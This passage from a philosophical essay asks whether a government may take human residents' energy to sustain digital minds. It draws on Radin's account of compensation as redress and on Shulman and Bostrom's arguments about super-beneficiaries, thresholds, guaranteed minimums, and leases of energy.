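A court that awards $100,000 to someone who has lost an arm seems to put a price on arms. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, argues that people understand such awards in conflicting ways. On what she calls a commodified conception, the payment is supposed to leave the victim as well off as she was before, as if she had sold the arm. On a noncommodified conception, no sum of money equals an arm. The payment is redress, in which the wrongdoer gives up something important to show that the victim had a right and that it was violated.

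If the $30 million is a price, it is too low, because the resident has already turned down that sum. The sum also may not show how much her neighbours valued what they sold. Radin considers a man who can earn $100,000 more by taking a job in a distant city, away from his wife. Some people infer that if he takes it, he values her company at less than $100,000. Radin thinks this doesn't follow, though her law students were divided and she couldn't change their minds.

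If the payment is redress, the government can pay the resident without claiming to have measured how much the valley meant to her. She might also find the money easier to accept. The Sioux tribes hold that accepting money for the Black Hills would end their claim, but redress could acknowledge a wrong and leave the claim open.

But redress can't justify the taking in advance, since planning to compensate someone for a wrong doesn't make it right to commit it. A high enough price might at least leave the resident no worse off, but the price offered here wouldn't, and she hasn't agreed to any price. So the case for taking her energy has to rest on how badly the digital minds need it.

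If the digital minds' need is great enough, the government may have done nothing wrong, and it is then unclear what the redress would be for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a view on which a duty outweighed by a stronger one still has some force, so a person who was right to break it may still have to apologise or compensate. On this view, the passenger who used the injector has to replace it, even though he was right to use it. Similarly, the government could be right to take the resident's energy and still have to make up for it.

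Radin thinks money can serve as redress because people care about it so much. A digital community prepared to spend $300 billion would give up only 0.01% of its budget by paying the resident $30 million, which might show her very little respect. Promising her energy from a later, larger supply would be a better acknowledgement, because energy is what the digital minds would miss. Radin also describes payments that give people the means to live well without pricing a loss or admitting fault. If the government takes the resident's heating, it should start by giving her another source of heat.

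Radin worries that routine compensation could slowly turn redress into a price. In a society that buys and sells most things, people who keep seeing payments follow injuries may come to regard freedom from injury as another commodity. Some reformers she discusses want to tie awards to a schedule, and she reproduces a nine-point scale used by insurers that starts at fright without physical damage and ends at death. The valley has good reason not to adopt a similar list of prices for homes and heating, because it would make it easier for a government to carry out many forced transfers.

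### Minds that would die and minds that would never exist

The number of minds at stake is uncertain. The valley's energy could sustain 1.2 million minds at Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 digital minds to one person. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources than people. If the ratio were two to one, the same energy would sustain only 20,000.

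If nobody has created these minds yet, no one dies when the residents keep their energy. A couple who want four more children can't make the state give them a neighbour's house, even if the children would be very happy there. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that people who think creating good new lives is important could regard a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. They also think most people would reject the strict view that only those who already exist matter, because it would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The forum post replies that someone can reject that strict view and still think that making more happy people is morally neutral. Even people who see some value in new lives would rarely take what an existing person needs to live in order to create them.

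Existing minds might want the energy so they can run faster, which Shulman and Bostrom count as a benefit even if only those who already exist matter. But a mind that can already expect to live a thousand years and wants a thousand more is not in danger, so its claim is much weaker than that of a mind about to die.

The forum post's guess that super-beneficiaries are unlikely to face death or serious suffering without a transfer may be too optimistic about the poorest digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead firms to keep deleting older minds and running newer ones on the same hardware, so that many minds would die young unless someone paid to keep them running. But a firm that deletes a mind is more responsible for its death than a resident heating her house, so a government should stop the firm from deleting minds before taking away the resident's heat.

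A digital mind may also survive being shut down. If the valley keeps a complete copy of its state, it can be restarted when there is more energy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for safety restrictions. The valley could do the same for minds that have to wait for power, and compensation would then go to the digital minds instead of the residents. A mind that was off for ten years could lose a great deal, especially if its friends had kept running a thousand times faster than humans think. But a mind that ran for one month in ten would still have a life, whereas a resident can't go nine months without food. If storage works reliably, the valley can put the residents first without killing anyone.

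### How many minds it would take

The case is hardest when the minds already exist and would die without the energy. An absolute bar would forbid the government to take the energy, however many minds died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this position with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

An absolute bar is easiest to defend when a transfer would involve using another person's body. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs. One explanation is that he would be using her, because the five could not survive without her body. But the power that reaches the resident's house would keep 120 minds running just as well if she had never been born. A right not to be used, which covers her body, labour and talents, therefore doesn't protect her energy supply. Someone who defends an absolute bar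 on taking it needs to show that she has some further right to it.

Other philosophers think a duty binds only up to a threshold, beyond which the results of respecting it are too bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of torturing an innocent person, which might be wrong if it saved two lives but permissible if it saved a thousand. On a sliding version of this view, lesser wrongs have lower thresholds. The government could then take the power for the resident's swimming pool to save a single mind. It might have to save a dozen to justify taking the power that heats her house and moving her somewhere else warm, and far more to justify leaving her to freeze.

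Suppose the government may take residents' energy and let them freeze only if this saves at least a thousand minds. One resident's energy would save 120 minds, so the government may not take it. But it may take the energy of nine residents, because that would save 1,080 minds, even though each resident would lose just as much. Requiring a thousand minds saved for each resident would remove this oddity. It would also protect all 10,000 residents even if 1.2 million minds would be lost, which many people would find hard to accept.

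A threshold can also give someone a reason to endanger more people to push the number at risk past it. This problem is mostly theoretical when the people are human, but digital minds would make it practical. If 500 minds were short of power, anyone who wanted the residents' energy could make another 600 copies and leave them without power. The valley would have to make whoever created the copies support them with their own energy and money before it took anything from the residents.

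The size of each mind's loss matters too. Philosophers disagree about how to compare one death with a million headaches, and a similar problem would arise if 1.2 million minds had to run a little more slowly. It would be hard to justify letting a resident freeze to prevent the slowdown, even if the small losses added up to a large total.

Someone who only adds up well-being doesn't need a threshold. Shulman and Bostrom say that under simple utilitarianism, we should give everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. A utilitarian would also have little reason to pay compensation. At the earlier figure of $167 a year per mind, $30 million could sustain about 180,000 digital minds for a year, so paying it to one resident would probably seem a waste, except perhaps as a way to avoid panic or war. Anyone who thinks the resident has a right to compensation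 is treating her claim as more than an amount of well-being to be added up.

### A nation that spends trillions on each citizen

Caviola compares humans to a peaceful but wasteful small nation, which might spend trillions of dollars on each person when the same resources could relieve poverty elsewhere. He suggests that some people might think it justified to take some of the resources or press the nation to use them better.

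The case for taking the nation's fuel depends a great deal on why it spends so much. If its citizens are air-conditioning the desert for fun, other countries have a strong case for taking some. But suppose each citizen has a rare illness and would die without a treatment that costs a trillion dollars a year. The nation would use just as much, but most of us would hesitate to call it waste. There are limits even then, since health services refuse to fund some treatments that cost too much. Still, refusing to pay for someone's treatment is easier to justify than taking away one that her own country provides.

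To a digital mind, humans would look like both versions of the nation, because they choose to have swimming pools but can't choose to live without food and warmth. The example therefore gives much stronger support for taking some of what humans don't need than for taking what they do need. It also gives no reason to take over human government, because the nation's neighbours could get the fuel without taking over its parliament. The neighbours shouldn't be the only judges of what counts as waste, since they would benefit from finding a lot of it.

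### The cost of guaranteeing a minimum

If the valley guarantees all 10,000 residents the energy they need, the cost to digital minds depends on how much energy there is.

| Energy available | Digital minds it could sustain | Share reserved for the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the residents need | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 10 times as much | 12 million | 10% |
| 10,000 times as much | 12 billion | 0.01% |

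An absolute bar on taking the residents' minimum energy sacrifices a larger share of the potential well-being when energy is scarcer. If there is 10,000 times as much energy as the residents need, a total utilitarian loses about 0.01% of what she hoped for, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise policy. If there is only as much as they need, she loses nearly everything. She gets less than 1% of the well-being that the energy could produce, assuming a digital life is about as good as a human one.

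The guarantee always uses energy that could sustain 1.2 million digital minds. Although this is a small percentage of the supply, that doesn't help minds that are about to shut down unless they can get power from the rest. Abundance makes that possible, but only while something limits copying. If 1.2 million minds doubled every month, their number would pass 12 billion in the fourteenth month.

The minimums that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for humans would set aside very different amounts of resources. A quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each of eight billion people would be 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the 0.01% in the compromise policy. Reserving 10% for existing humanity would require a total utilitarian to give up about a thousand times as much as the compromise does. Their least demanding minimum is access for everyone to a fantastically good life,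 including the option of becoming posthuman, rather than a fixed share.

According to the forum post, Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well. That could justify a larger human share in a very rich world, but not letting existing digital minds die so that humans could live that well. A share of distant galaxies also doesn't settle who gets the valley's power this winter.

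Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans simply because they are human would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and their warning applies to any share reserved for humans on that basis. An appeal to community ties wouldn't always favour humans, because a resident may have closer ties to a digital assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

A guarantee based on need is easier to defend. The forum post compares it to disability benefits, which few people consider unfair to those who don't receive them. But the valley would have to apply the same rule to digital minds. Suppose an old digital mind can run only on obsolete hardware that uses as much power as a human. If the valley guarantees the residents' energy because they can't live on less, it should guarantee this mind's energy too, even though 120 newer minds could run on the same power.

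Bostrom and Shulman also argue for firm protection because, if expropriations, wars and revolutions kept happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society seized property once a century and everything then happened a thousand times faster, there would be a seizure about every five weeks, and residents could hardly rely on a guarantee reconsidered that often.

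### Leases and revocable sales

The government rarely needs to take anything permanently. If digital minds are short of power this winter, it can take some of the resident's surplus until spring and pay her rent. Governments have done the same with ships and houses in wartime. A voluntary lease would be better still, because she could set her own terms.

But buyers may create people who depend on the leased energy. When a ten-year lease ends, the resident may have to choose between renewing it and shutting down 120 minds, so her freedom to take the energy back puts them in danger. A year's notice might not be enough, because a new power station could take several calendar years to build, even if a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would have a thousand subjective years to think about the problem. The buyers would need a reserve supply or reliable storage before they created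 minds that run on leased energy.

A revocable sale is one the resident could later undo. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, consider rules that could allow this, mainly for sales of cultural property. Some depend on changed circumstances or new information, and others make the seller liable. In the valley, the resident might be able to cancel if she lost her fortune or learned that the buyers had hidden a coming shortage, but not if she changed her mind. She might also have to cover the buyers' costs. Powering 120 minds elsewhere would cost about $20,000 a year at the earlier figure, which she could easily pay from $10 million but couldn't pay if she had lost it. The valley could solve this by holding back part of the price when she sold. Buyers would pay less for energy they might lose, and some residents would prefer the higher price of a permanent sale.

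Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, which favours leases and revocable sales for anything above a protected minimum. If there still wasn't enough energy for everyone's minimum, and the digital minds could neither wait in storage nor get power elsewhere, the government might have to take energy that a resident needed. It should then move her somewhere with food and heat at the digital community's expense, since $30 million is no use to her if she can't buy them. She would lose her home for a while, so she should have the right to return when the shortage ends.
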